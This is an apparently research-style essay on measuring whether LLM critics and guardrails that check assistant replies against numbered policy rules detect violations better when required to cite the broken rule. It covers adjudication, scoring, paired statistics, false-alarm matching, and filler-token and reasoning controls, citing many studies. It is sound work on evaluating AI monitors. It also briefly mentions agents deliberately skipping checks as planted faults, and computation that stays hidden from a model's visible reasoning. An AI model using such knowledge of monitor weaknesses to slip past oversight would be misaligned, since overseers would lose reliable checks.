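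The policies that Zhang and colleagues wrote in an invented vocabulary are a demanding test for new rules, because the concepts are fictional and a critic can't rely on what it already knows about safety. A poor score is harder to interpret, because a critic may understand ordinary policies well and still struggle with invented terms, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that real policies look like this.

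### Violations that annotators cannot name

Real replies need people to label them, and the usual instructions ask annotators to record each violation with the rule it breaks. This favours a critic that must also cite a rule. Suppose the assistant had written "Don't worry, you'll have your £35 back before the weekend." An annotator with six rules would probably find rule 4, but one with sixty might sense that something is wrong, fail to find the rule and mark the reply as clean. If a verdict-only critic then flags the reply, that counts as a false alarm. If a citation-required critic stays silent because it couldn't find the rule either, that counts as correct.

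(This concerns only replies that do break a listed rule. If a reply is unpleasant but breaks none, "no violation" is the correct label.)

Annotators miss many problems. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Where the critic found a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it seriously lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and reading its criticism may have swayed the reviewers.

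Labels assigned by design have the same weakness. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) pairs requests that would lead a professional to breach a code of ethics with harmless requests set in the same situation. Specialists then labeled models' answers. According to the final labels, 13.6% of the 660 answers to the harmless requests still breached the code. The figure rises to 21% if every annotator's rating counts separately, so it also depends on how the researchers settle disagreements.

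Using a critic's own flags as labels would be worse. *Privacy Washing* (2026) looked for company practices that contradict promises in the same privacy policy. A small classifier flagged 71 pairs of statements and a panel of three language models confirmed 126, but only 14 pairs appeared in both lists. If either list had been used as the answer key, the other method would have scored very poorly. The panel couldn't replace human reviewers either, since for nine companies it rejected every pair that a reviewer had judged genuine.

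The remedy is blind adjudication. Researchers collect every reply that either critic flagged, remove the verdicts and citations, shuffle the replies and give them to people who don't know which critic flagged what. Anichkov and colleagues hid their judge's verdicts because annotators who see a model's verdict tend to approve it. The adjudicators should first decide whether each reply breaks any rule, and only then say which. They also need a way to record that a reply clearly breaks a rule when they can't agree on which one.

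Here is what this could change, counting only the replies that one critic flagged and the other didn't:

| Flagged only by | Replies | Violations under the original labels | Violations after adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation-required critic | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Verdict-only critic | 30 | 10 | 18 |

Under the original labels, the citation-required critic has five more hits and 15 fewer false alarms, so it's plainly better. After adjudication, it has three fewer hits and seven fewer false alarms, which may mean only that it has a higher threshold for flagging violations.

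Replies that both critics flagged, or that neither did, can't affect these differences, but they do affect the hit rates, because violations that both critics missed still count toward the total. The adjudicators therefore also need a random sample of the replies that neither critic flagged.

Adjudication won't remove all doubt. In *TenetBench*, all three specialist annotators agreed on whether a clause was breached for only 75% of the items. When annotators disagree like this, it's worth checking whether the comparison between the critics gives the same result without the disputed replies.

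### Substantive violations and surface errors

Zhang and colleagues complain that DynaBench, the benchmark of user-written rules on which Li and colleagues tested their critic, includes rules such as "Never use emojis" and "Thank the customer when signing off". Breaking a rule like these is a surface error, which a critic can catch by looking for particular characters or words. Breaking rule 4 is a substantive violation, because to catch it the critic has to recognise that "on your card by Friday" is a promise and that no one has inspected the kettle.

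Current model judges already tend to focus on surface errors. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot answers, pooled errors found by people and model judges, then validated them. The model judges concentrated on explicit language mistakes and easily verified cultural claims. People found a broader range, including errors that only someone who knows the culture would notice.

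A test made up mostly of surface errors could overstate or understate the benefit of citing a rule. Having to cite a rule might remind the critic to look for emojis and produce a large gain that has nothing to do with refunds. Or both critics might catch every emoji, leaving no room for a difference. Researchers should report surface errors separately from other violations, and probably report violations by omission as a third group.

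In the clinical study, the benchmark's grader caught 91% of the planted faults overall but none of the 38 in which the agent had deliberately skipped a laboratory check. The nine faults in unaltered runs were similar. In each, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. The grader had passed all of these runs, so they can't show how often it misses real faults, but they do show that real agents make the kind of fault it never caught. In the shop, failing to state the return deadline would be a similar omission, and a critic that reads only what the assistant wrote could easily overlook it.

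### Counting a catch

Detection scores must depend only on the critic's verdicts. If a catch counts only when the critic names the right rule, a verdict-only critic scores zero however many violations it detects, so the exact-match score that Zhang and colleagues use can't compare the two critics. For turns that contain a violation, Yang and colleagues count a catch whichever guideline the judge names, and this test should do the same. A critic that flags the kettle reply under rule 5 has one hit and one wrong citation. A critic that writes "violation" but omits the rule number also has a hit.

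A critic may get credit for flagging a broken reply for a bad reason, but its false-alarm rate will reveal whether it was merely lucky, because a lucky critic flags clean replies about as often as broken ones. A misleading cue is a bigger danger than luck. If most of the broken replies in a test are curt, a critic that tends to flag curt replies will look skilled. Pairing each broken reply with a clean one on the same subject and in the same tone, much as Anichkov and colleagues paired their requests, removes most of that advantage.

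Scoring becomes much harder when critics write complaints in their own words. A person or program, usually called a matcher, then has to decide whether a complaint refers to the known error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, shows how much can depend on the matcher. The researchers ran the same judge on the same outputs twice, once with the output alone and once with the material the output was supposed to respect. The paper covers seven public datasets and also includes a test of required citations. One dataset, RAGTruth, contains answers that models wrote from retrieved passages, with the errors marked by human annotators.

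Kumar and colleagues used two matchers on RAGTruth. The generous one was a small language model that decided whether a complaint identified the marked error. The strict one gave credit when text quoted in the complaint overlapped with the marked words. These are the shares of marked errors that the judge found:

| Matcher | Judge sees the answer only | Judge also sees the source |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65% | 91% |
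| Strict | 95% | 92% |

Both rows score the same complaints, but giving the judge the source raises its score greatly in one row and lowers it by three points in the other, a drop that could be chance. The strict matcher checked wording closely but was very lax about meaning. Without the source, the judge quoted large parts of the answer, so its quotations overlapped with the marked errors whether or not it had understood what was wrong.

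The generous figures are probably nearer the truth. When Kumar and colleagues paired complaints with errors from unrelated answers, the generous matcher accepted only 3 of 300. On a sample of the same decisions, a model from a different family accepted 65% of the complaints made without the source, compared with the original matcher's 67%, and both accepted 91% of those made with it. But on a set of news summaries, the second model accepted about 20 points fewer than the original matcher, both with and without the source. Kumar and colleagues had no person check the matching, and they say they can't put a limit on the bias.

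Other results in the paper need no matcher, because people had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. On these claims, the source raised three judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the share of clean claims left alone) from 0.57–0.59 to 0.78–0.80. The source therefore helps, and only the size of its benefit on RAGTruth is in doubt.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, found the same problem in benchmarks that ask a detector to mark where an error is. The same prediction scored anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the correct answers marked characters, words, names or whole sentences, and on which score was used with each. A verdict-only critic and a citation-required critic write different amounts, so a matcher could easily favour one of them. Labelling each whole reply as violating or clean avoids the problem.

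### Scoring the citation

The rule number needs a separate score, only for the citation-required critic. When a reply breaks one rule, the share of hits in which the critic names the gold rule is enough. When a reply breaks several, the critic may name one correctly and miss the rest, so it's best to report both how often it names at least one gold rule and how often it names them all.

Some critics must also quote the words that break the rule, so a program can check part of their justification. Anichkov and colleagues required this of their judge and searched for each quotation in the answer it came from. They had decided in advance to count only exact matches, and found just 62.3% of 1,343 quotations. Most of the failures were trivial, since the judge had dropped formatting symbols in 288 cases and shortened or reordered the text in 133. Allowing for these raises the figure to 93.7%, just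 short of their 95% target. The other 85 quotations don't occur in the answers at all.

An exact-match check would therefore have made the judge appear to invent quotations several times more often than it did. Even a perfect quotation proves only that the words are in the reply, so a critic could accurately quote "Please send it back within 30 days" and still be wrong that it breaks rule 4. The check also suits prohibitions better than requirements, because a reply that leaves out a required return deadline contains no offending words to quote. Anichkov and colleagues applied it only to prohibitions.

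Asking another model whether the explanation is correct is a poor alternative. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 models explain why a rule system had denied a request, for example for public housing. The rule systems were computer programs, so he could calculate exactly which rules had caused each denial. Three model judges then rated 2,800 explanations of denials that had several causes, and gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness.

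Most of the explanations named a true reason, so high ratings were often deserved, but the judges' ratings barely distinguished these explanations from the rest (AUC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing). If judges scored a citation-required critic this way, it would appear to justify its verdicts well almost regardless of which rules it cited.

The judges did much better when asked a more concrete question, whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. The best judge reached an AUC of 0.97 and the weakest 0.67, but Arunkumar could tell them apart only because he had the calculated answers. For the kettle reply, "Does rule 4 forbid this sentence?" is probably a better question than "Is this a good explanation?", but a model's answers to it still need checking against gold rules that people chose.

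## Comparing the same critic with and without a required citation

Once researchers have labelled replies and a scoring method, they can run one critic on the same replies several times, changing only what it has to write. Keeping everything else the same and deciding what counts as an improvement both take some care.

### Three versions of one critic

Two versions are enough to show whether the requirement changes the verdicts, and a third helps to show how. All three read the same reply and the same six numbered rules. On the kettle reply, a correct critic would write:

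| Version | Output | What comes before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | "violation" | The prompt |
| Verdict-first | "violation, rule 4" | The prompt, which now asks for a rule after the verdict |
| Citation-first | "rule 4, violation" | The prompt, which now asks for a rule before the verdict, and the words "rule 4" |

Both citing versions should name the most relevant rule for every reply, even a clean one. If the citation-first critic wrote "none" for clean replies, citing a rule would already give the verdict, and the test could no longer compare citing before the verdict with citing after it.

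Having the critic name the nearest rule for every reply may hide a weakness of the ordinary format, in which clean replies get no citation. A critic that cites only broken rules may drop a suspicion because it can't find a rule to match. Anyone who plans to deploy the ordinary format should test it as a fourth version.

The rest of the prompt has to stay the same, because small differences in wording can change the results a lot. When Kumar and colleagues asked a judge whether a response satisfied every constraint in the user's instruction, instead of whether it was good, the share of satisfied constraints that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 55.3% to 40.5%. That change didn't involve citation. If the citing prompts tell the critic to check the reply against each rule, the verdict-only prompt should too. It should also number the rules, even though the critic doesn't have to give a number.

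Writing each prompt in several wordings also helps, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. The critic should be a model that hasn't been trained to cite rules, because a verdict without a citation would be an unfamiliar format for a model with that training.

### What the order of the output can show

When the verdict-first critic writes "violation, rule 4", the words "rule 4" can't have caused the verdict, because the critic wrote them after it. A researcher could stop the critic after its first word and get the same verdict.

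Any difference between the verdict-only and verdict-first critics must therefore come from the instruction. Being told that it will have to name a rule may change how the verdict-first critic processes the reply and the rules before it writes anything. The citation-first critic gets much the same instruction but has already cited a rule when it gives its verdict. Comparing the two citing critics shows the effect of writing the citation first, although part of that effect could come from the extra tokens before the verdict, regardless of their content.

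Suppose the verdict-only and verdict-first critics each catch 60% of violations and the citation-first critic catches 66%, all at the same false-alarm rate. Then citing a rule helped only when the critic wrote the citation before the verdict. If the verdict-first critic also catches 66%, the instruction to cite a rule produced the gain by itself, and writing the citation first added nothing.

Writing the rule first could also make the critic miss violations. If it begins with "rule 5" on the kettle reply, it will probably check whether the refund exceeds the price paid, find that it doesn't, and pass the reply. Yang and colleagues blamed most of GPT-5's missed violations on this kind of mismatch. A verdict-first critic can also overlook rule 4, but it hasn't written down the wrong rule before it decides.

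The order argument can fail because of the software around the critic. Some programs reject a "violation" verdict that has no rule number and ask the critic again, so the missing citation affects which verdict is recorded. Beam search, which builds several candidate outputs in parallel and returns the most probable one, has a similar effect because the text after the verdict helps determine which candidate is returned. Critics can also contradict themselves, for example by writing "violation, rule 4, although the reply complies with it". Researchers should generate one output at a time, record the first verdict, and count contradictions separately.

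Research on question answering offers a rough comparison of the two orders. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that cite sources while they write with systems that add citations after finishing the text. Two expert annotators checked 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. The cited sources supported every claim in 78% of outputs when citations were added afterwards and 69% when they were added during writing. The annotators found invented or otherwise illegitimate citations in 37% of the outputs cited afterwards and 41% of those cited during writing.

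These figures favour citing afterwards, but they are weak evidence about the effect of citation order. The methods, four in each group, differed in training and retrieval as well as in when they cited. On two of the four datasets, the methods that cited afterwards received a finished sentence and only had to attach a source, while the others also had to write or rewrite the sentence.

Some of the differences also look like a shift in the threshold for citing. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims, the best correctness score for citing while writing was 94%, but with only 27% of the expected citations. The corresponding figures for citing afterwards were 75% and 74%, so the systems that cited while writing may just have been more reluctant to cite. More importantly, Saxena and colleagues measured citation quality, not how well violations were detected. Their results are a reason to test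 both orders, but they don't show which would give a critic better verdicts.

### Critics that reason before they answer

Many current models write out reasoning before their answer, often where the user can't see it. With these models, asking for the verdict before the citation doesn't stop the citation requirement from affecting the verdict. A critic that knows it must cite a rule can work out in its reasoning that rule 4 applies, then decide and write "violation, rule 4".

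The guardrail built by Li and colleagues, for example, has probably picked out the relevant clause by the time it writes "unsafe". It takes ten hidden steps before its verdict, four on the user's intent and six on the policies. During training, the six policy steps had to carry enough information for the model to reconstruct a summary of the relevant clauses and of why the text broke them.

Even with hidden reasoning, comparing the verdict-only and verdict-first critics still shows whether requiring a citation changes the verdicts, which is what most designers want to know. But the comparison no longer shows whether the instruction alone was enough to change them or whether the critic had to write the rule down somewhere.

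The simplest remedy is to turn the reasoning off, if the model allows it, but that may leave a much weaker critic. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained guardrails that can judge each rule with or without written reasoning. On cases they had labelled as hard, one 4-billion-parameter guardrail scored an F1 of 21.8 out of 100 without reasoning and 44.9 with it. A citation might help a critic only when it has no other chance to work through the rules, so it's best to run all three versions with and without reasoning.

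When a critic's reasoning can't be turned off, researchers can ask for only a verdict first, then ask which rule applies in a second message. The critic doesn't see the citation requirement until it has given its verdict, so the requirement can't affect the verdict, however much the critic reasons. This setup is also a useful comparison for the citing critics, because it gives an auditor a rule to look up without changing the verdicts. If a verdict-first critic detects violations no better than this one, researchers can ask for the rule afterwards without making detection worse.

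Researchers can also have the critic reason once, under a prompt that doesn't mention citation, and then give that reasoning to all three versions. Any remaining difference must arise after the reasoning. However, a citation requirement may help mainly by making the critic search the rules while it reasons, and this method removes that effect. Finding no difference would therefore be weak evidence about how the requirement affects the same critic in normal use.

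It isn't an experiment to read the model's reasoning, where it's shown, and compare the replies in which the critic mentioned a rule before deciding with those in which it didn't. The critic will tend to mention a rule when the violation is obvious, and obvious violations are easier to catch anyway.

### Counting the replies on which the critics disagree

Because each version judges the same replies, the analysis can compare the critics reply by reply. Suppose researchers run a verdict-only critic and a citing critic on 400 violations and 400 clean replies, with these results:

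| | Violations | Clean replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both critics flag | 220 | 30 |
| Only the verdict-only critic flags | 20 | 10 |
| Only the citing critic flags | 48 | 42 |
| Neither flags | 112 | 318 |

The verdict-only critic catches 240 violations, or 60%, and the citing critic catches 268, or 67%. Both critics catch the same 220 and miss the same 112, so the difference comes entirely from the other 68, of which the citing critic catches 48 and the verdict-only critic 20.

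McNemar's test asks whether that split could be chance. If the critics were equally likely to catch a violation, each of the 68 would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss, and about 34 should fall on each. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

(48 − 20)² / (48 + 20) = 28² / 68 ≈ 11.5

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in a thousand experiments. Treating 240 and 268 as results from two unrelated sets of 400 violations would give a statistic of only about 4.2, which chance alone would exceed about once in 25 experiments. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because it removes the variation caused by some violations being easier to find than others. The paired comparison also gives a range for the size of the gain, roughly 3 to 11 percentage points.

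The test assumes that violations are independent, but they often aren't. Kumar and colleagues, for example, had 562 marked errors in 400 answers, and a judge that misunderstands an answer may miss every error in it. They therefore calculated their ranges of uncertainty by resampling whole answers instead of single errors. If several of a shop's replies come from the same conversation, the shop should likewise resample whole conversations.

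Random variation between runs would have changed some of these verdicts anyway, so we can't conclude that citing revealed 48 violations and hid 20. The amount of variation depends on the critic. Li and colleagues ran several models 15 times on the same 100 examples from DynaBench, varying the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.05 percentage points for the version of Qwen3-4B that answers immediately and 2.65 for the version that reasons first.

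Running the verdict-only critic twice gives a baseline for this jitter. If its two runs disagree on 40 violations, most of the 68 disagreements in the table may also be jitter. Jitter is equally likely to favour either critic, so it doesn't make a difference like 48 against 20 more likely than the test allows for. But it does make it impossible to tell whether the critic caught a particular violation because of the citation.

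The size of the disagreement is worth reporting even when the totals barely differ. Kazemi Rad and colleagues made a similar comparison for reasoning. Whenever one of their guardrails chose to reason about a rule, they also had it judge the rule without reasoning. By the end of training, in whichever of the two models gained less, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 20% of these cases and made a right one wrong in about 18%. The net gain was about two points, even though the verdict changed in well over a third of cases. Some of those changes were probably jitter too.

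The table also allows a fair comparison of the critics' citations on the 220 violations that both caught, if the verdict-only critic names its rules in a separate request afterwards. Scoring both critics on the same violations avoids penalizing either one for catching more of the subtle ones.

### More catches but worse discrimination

So far the citing critic looks better, but the clean replies change the picture. The verdict-only critic flags 40 of them and the citing critic flags 72, so false alarms rise from 10% to 18%. The formula for d' combines the two rates:

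| Critic | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 |
| Citing | 67% | 18% | 0.44 | −0.92 | 1.36 |

The critic that must cite a rule catches more violations but is worse at telling them apart from acceptable replies. It mostly flags more replies of both kinds. If one reply in a hundred breaks a rule, then in 10,000 replies it will catch about seven more violations than the critic that doesn't have to cite one, and raise about 790 more false alarms.

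The drop in d' is less certain than the rise in false alarms. With the numbers above, the change in d' could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.37 to a rise of 0.01. So the experiment doesn't quite prove that citing made the critic worse at telling the two kinds of reply apart, but a real improvement is unlikely. Someone who ran only McNemar's test on the violations would have concluded with great confidence that citing helped.

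### Comparing hits at equal false-alarm rates

If each critic's d' stays the same when its threshold moves, we can calculate the share of violations it would catch at the other's false-alarm rate. At 18% false alarms, the verdict-only critic would catch about 73% of violations, compared with the citing critic's 67%. At 10%, the citing critic would catch about 53%, compared with the verdict-only critic's 60%. These figures depend on the earlier assumption that the evidence from broken and clean replies has the same spread, so it's safer to move the thresholds and count the violations caught and the false alarms.

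To compare the critics at the same false-alarm rate, researchers need a score for each reply, not just a verdict. Just before a critic writes its verdict, it assigns one probability to "violation" and another to "no violation". Researchers can use the probability of "violation" as the score and flag every reply that scores above a cut-off, whichever verdict the critic writes. They choose a cut-off for each critic so that each flags, say, 10% of clean replies, and then compare how many violations each catches.

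A citation-first critic is harder to score, because the probability it assigns to a violation depends on the rule it has just written. That probability may be close to 1 after it writes "rule 4" and close to 0 after it writes "rule 5". Its score should therefore be an average over several runs, since it may cite different rules in different runs.

Many companies that sell access to models don't reveal these probabilities. Repeated votes can take their place. Each critic judges every reply five times, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary, and researchers change the number of votes needed to flag a reply. In this example, three votes give the same rates as before:

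| Votes needed | Verdict-only: hits | Verdict-only: false alarms | Citing: hits | Citing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 46% | 5% | 53% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| 2 of 5 | 73% | 18% | 76% | 26% |

In every row the citing critic has more hits but also more false alarms, so the fair comparison is between rows with the same false alarm rate. At 10% false alarms, the verdict-only critic needs three votes and catches 60% of violations, while the citing critic needs four and catches 53%. At 18%, the verdict-only critic catches 73% and the citing critic 67%. False alarm rates rarely match this closely in real results, so researchers will usually have to estimate the hit rate between two rows.

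Votes work only if the critic's verdicts vary. Qwen3-4B's accuracy hardly changed in Li and colleagues' repeated runs, which suggests that it would usually give five identical votes, and then changing the threshold wouldn't change the verdict. The critic could instead rate its suspicion from 1 to 5, but models often give most responses the same rating. When Kumar and colleagues had a judge rate 298 responses this way, 192 got a 5. Asking for a rating also changes the output, so every version of the critic would have to give one.

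Researchers should choose the false-alarm rate before they see the results. Which critic does better may depend on the rate, so a researcher who chose it afterward could pick the winner. It makes sense to base the rate on how many false alarms the shop will tolerate. Testing at a very low rate requires many clean replies, because a 1% rate on 400 clean replies is only four false alarms.

Researchers should choose the cut-offs using a tuning set of replies that aren't in the test set. The two false-alarm rates on the test replies will then be close but not identical, so researchers should report both. They can also rebuild the paired table at the new cut-offs and apply McNemar's test to the violations, which now compares how many each version catches at nearly the same false-alarm rate. A good way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample the conversations in both sets many times, choosing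 new cut-offs each time.

### What published experiments have tested

The papers where one might expect this comparison don't include it. Li and colleagues came closest with an ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. They removed the part of the training objective that teaches the guardrail to write its answer. But the answer is a single string containing both the verdict and the rule number, so the ablation removed the training for both.

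No known published experiment keeps the rules visible and removes only the rule number. Kazemi Rad and colleagues' guardrail gives a separate verdict for each rule, so every verdict is already tied to a rule. Their main ablations compare rewards, stages of training and amounts of reasoning, but none replaces the separate verdicts with a single overall one. Xiao and colleagues, whose critic writes a diagnosis after its verdict, compare training rewards and stages, but they don't compare that format with a verdict alone.

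In the closest test, Kumar and colleagues required the critic to cite evidence instead of a rule. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in 166 answers from RAGTruth. In one condition, it received the source passages as ordinary text. In another, the researchers numbered the source sentences, and the judge had to cite one for each complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per clean answer, and the share of marked errors found fell from 92.7% to 92.2%.

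Kumar and colleagues call this the easiest gain in precision they measured and recommend requiring a citation for each error, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Only 33 of the 166 answers were clean, so the averages correspond to about 111 false complaints without citations and 95 with them. If each of these 206 complaints were equally likely to fall in either condition, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time. The true uncertainty could be larger or smaller, depending on how complaints cluster within answers and how often the same ones recur. The paper gives no range for this result, which comes from a single run with one judge. The researchers had predicted that false complaints would fall by at least 25%, but they fell by 14%.

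Even if the drop in false complaints is reliable, the citation requirement may not have caused it. The researchers numbered the sentences and required citations at the same time, and numbering alone might help a judge keep track of what it has read. A third condition, with numbered sentences and no citations, would have separated the two effects. The averages also don't show how many clean answers received no complaints. The judge averaged nearly three false complaints per clean answer, so it may have flagged almost all of these answers in both conditions. If so, the citation requirement would have shortened its lists of complaints without changing its verdict on any whole answer.

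Another test in the same paper comes closer to naming rules. It used IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required length or format. The judge saw the instruction and a model's response. In one condition it described any failings in its own words, and in another it could only name the types of constraint that the response had broken. It wrongly flagged 51.9% of the satisfied constraints when it wrote freely and 60.5% when it had to name types.

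This suggests that naming rules can make a critic flag more often. But the comparison is flawed. A program matched the free descriptions to constraints by keyword, and any it missed would make the free-text judge look more accurate. The researchers also counted a free-text complaint if it appeared in any of three votes, but counted a named type only if it appeared in most of them. That stricter threshold should have reduced false alarms for the judge that named types, which makes its higher false-alarm rate more striking.

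In a separate experiment on IFEval, a list of 25 constraint types raised the judge's hit rate by 7.7 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by 19. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that false alarms would stay level or fall. Because both rates rose, as in the worked example, these results don't show whether the judge got better at finding broken constraints. That would require comparing hit rates at the same false-alarm rate.

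Citing evidence and citing rules may well affect a critic differently. Having to find a source sentence may make a judge drop a complaint, while seeing a list of rule types may lead it to raise new ones. This is a guess, but it's a good reason not to assume that if citing evidence lowers the false-alarm rate, citing rules will too.

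## Giving both critics the same computation

If a citing critic catches more violations at the same false-alarm rate, the gain may still come from the extra computation that citing involves. A language model does one forward pass, a run of its whole network, for every token it writes. A citation-first critic needs only a few extra passes to write "rule 4". But if it reasons before it answers, having to give a rule number may lead it to work through all six rules, which can add hundreds of passes. Some programs call the critic once for each rule, so it reads the reply six times.

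A verdict-first critic with its reasoning turned off needs no control for extra computation, because it writes nothing before its verdict. Citation-first critics and any critic that reasons do need one.

### Tokens, price and waiting time

Researchers first have to decide what to hold equal. Suppose the rules and the reply take up 1,000 tokens, a citing critic writes 250 tokens including its reasoning, and a verdict-only critic writes 2. The prices below come from Kumar and colleagues, who list Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written.

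| Held equal | Citing critic | One verdict-only run | Verdict-only runs needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 250 | 2 | 125 |
| Tokens read and written | 1,250 | 1,002 | About 1 |
| Price per million replies | $925 | $305 | 3 |
| Waiting time | 250 passes in sequence | 2 passes in sequence | No number matches, since the runs can happen at once |

A control with three votes may therefore get more computation than the rule-citing critic, the same amount or less, depending on the measure. Matching the tokens written before the verdict makes the most sense for testing whether naming a rule does anything that other writing wouldn't. A shop choosing between two critics cares more about price, and also about waiting time if the critic has to approve each reply before the customer sees it.

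### Filler tokens

The purest control is to have the verdict-only critic write meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before its verdict. These add forward passes but no content. If this critic catches as many violations as the citing critic, the citation wasn't needed.

Early evidence suggested that filler didn't help. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning with dots on eight multiple-choice tasks. They tried every length up to that of the model's longest reasoning for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task, and it fell slightly on a few.

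Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that models can learn to use filler. The researchers trained a very small model (34 million parameters) to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With dots before the answer, it reached 100% accuracy on a version of the task that it couldn't solve without them, even after five times as many training steps. But it learned to use the dots only when its training also included worked solutions that split the problem into independent parts, rather than solutions in which each step depended on the last.

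When a model writes a word, that word goes back in at the bottom of the network, and the next pass can build on it. A filler dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry a result back this way. Filler therefore suits work that can be done in parallel, such as comparing a reply with six separate rules. It is much less suited to a chain of steps where each depends on the last, as would happen if rule 4 had an exception for faulty goods, and that exception had its own exception for goods bought on sale.

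*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves an extreme case for an idealised model that must decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The model needs written reasoning about as long as the string. If it can write only dots, the number of dots it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the string's length. So two critics that write the same number of tokens can do very different amounts of useful computation.

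Recent large models gain from filler without special training, at least on some tasks. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, but on sums of two recalled facts it rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, and counting or alphabet sequences helped less when scrambled.

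Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and found that filler improved scores by up to 13 percentage points, depending on the filler, the task and the model. For one model, the fillers that were most harmful with no examples in the prompt were the most helpful with ten. Another model's multiplication score fell from about 91% without filler to nearly zero after lists of animals or colours, because it stopped using the required answer format.

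Results from wider testing are mixed. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains on question answering and mathematics, with larger gains for smaller models. *Think Fast* (2026), which used counting sequences of 10 to 1,000 numbers, reports no effect on its combined benchmarks.

Even when filler helps, extra computation may not be the reason. Brauer and colleagues swapped the model's internal states at the filler positions between pairs of questions, and the answer often changed, so those positions held information about the question. But in one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from taking in anything from the question, and filler still helped, even though the model can't have been working on the problem there. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model spread its attention, or shifted the position of the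 answer.

A filler control is much more informative if it closes the gap between the critics than if it doesn't, because a remaining gap may only mean that the critic can't use the filler. Researchers should use their tuning set to choose among several kinds of filler, placing each after the rules and the reply.

### Controls with real content

Other controls have the critic write something meaningful other than a choice of rule before its verdict. The most natural is a free explanation, in which the critic must say what it notices about the reply without naming a rule. On the kettle reply, it might write "The assistant gives a day for the refund, which could be too soon." If this critic does as well as the one that cites a rule, thinking aloud is enough to explain any benefit from citing.

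The weakness of this control is that the explanation may identify a rule without giving its number. For example, "The assistant promises money before anyone has inspected the kettle" describes a violation of rule 4. If this critic and the citing critic then performed equally well, that would show only that the critic doesn't need to write the number. It might still need to work out which rule applies. Researchers can have someone count how many explanations point to a particular rule, but they shouldn't drop those explanations, since a critic will tend to write them when the violation is clear.

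Another option is to have the critic copy the sentence from the reply that is most likely to break a rule, much as McDonnell and colleagues asked their workers for quotations. A quotation is harder to turn into a rule citation, and requiring one tests whether any demand for specific grounds would help. Copying also makes the critic process the reply closely without requiring it to process the rules. When a reply breaks a rule by leaving something out, there is nothing to quote, so results for omissions should be reported separately.

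In the remaining content control, a program picks one of the six rules at random, such as "Never ask for a full card number," and the critic copies it out before giving its verdict. Like a citing critic, this critic rereads part of the list and has rule text in front of it when it decides, but it hasn't searched for the rule that applies. One draw in six will be the right rule, which makes the control slightly too helpful. The citing critic must also copy out its rule in full, or the control critic will write more.

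Rereading may well have its own effect. In *Think Fast*, repeating the question moderately improved the scores of GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models, even though adding filler had not. An easy extra check is to show every critic the list of rules twice.

But copying text can also make a judge less accurate. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries against long source documents, and in one condition it had to restate the document before judging. Accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665 on 500 pairs of summaries, and false alarms rose, although they had predicted an accuracy gain of at least five points. An automatic check found the restatements mostly faithful, so errors in them probably didn't cause the drop.

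As a control, the judge restated its rubric instead of the source, using the same number of tokens. Accuracy fell by a further 0.020, to about 0.645, though this drop could be chance. On a question-answering task, restating the source made almost no difference. The experiment was a single run with one judge, but it gives no sign that extra tokens help by themselves. Accuracy was lowest with the rubric, the text most like a list of rules.

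This can make a comparison with the random-rule control misleading. Suppose the verdict-only critic catches 60% of violations, the citing critic 63% and the random-rule critic 55%. The citing critic beats its control by eight points, but five of those come from the irrelevant rule lowering the control's score. Every control therefore needs a comparison with the verdict-only critic as well as the citing critic.

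Writing can also change the critic's threshold for flagging a reply. In another condition, Kumar and colleagues' judge had to do the restatement step without a source, and its hits fell from 83% to 65% and its false alarms from 54% to 43%. Each control should therefore have its own cut-off, set so that all the controls flag the same share of clean replies.

### Spending the same money on votes

The most important control for a buyer is to have the verdict-only critic vote several times. If three short verdicts cost as much as one citation and catch as many violations, the citation is worth buying only if it is useful to auditors.

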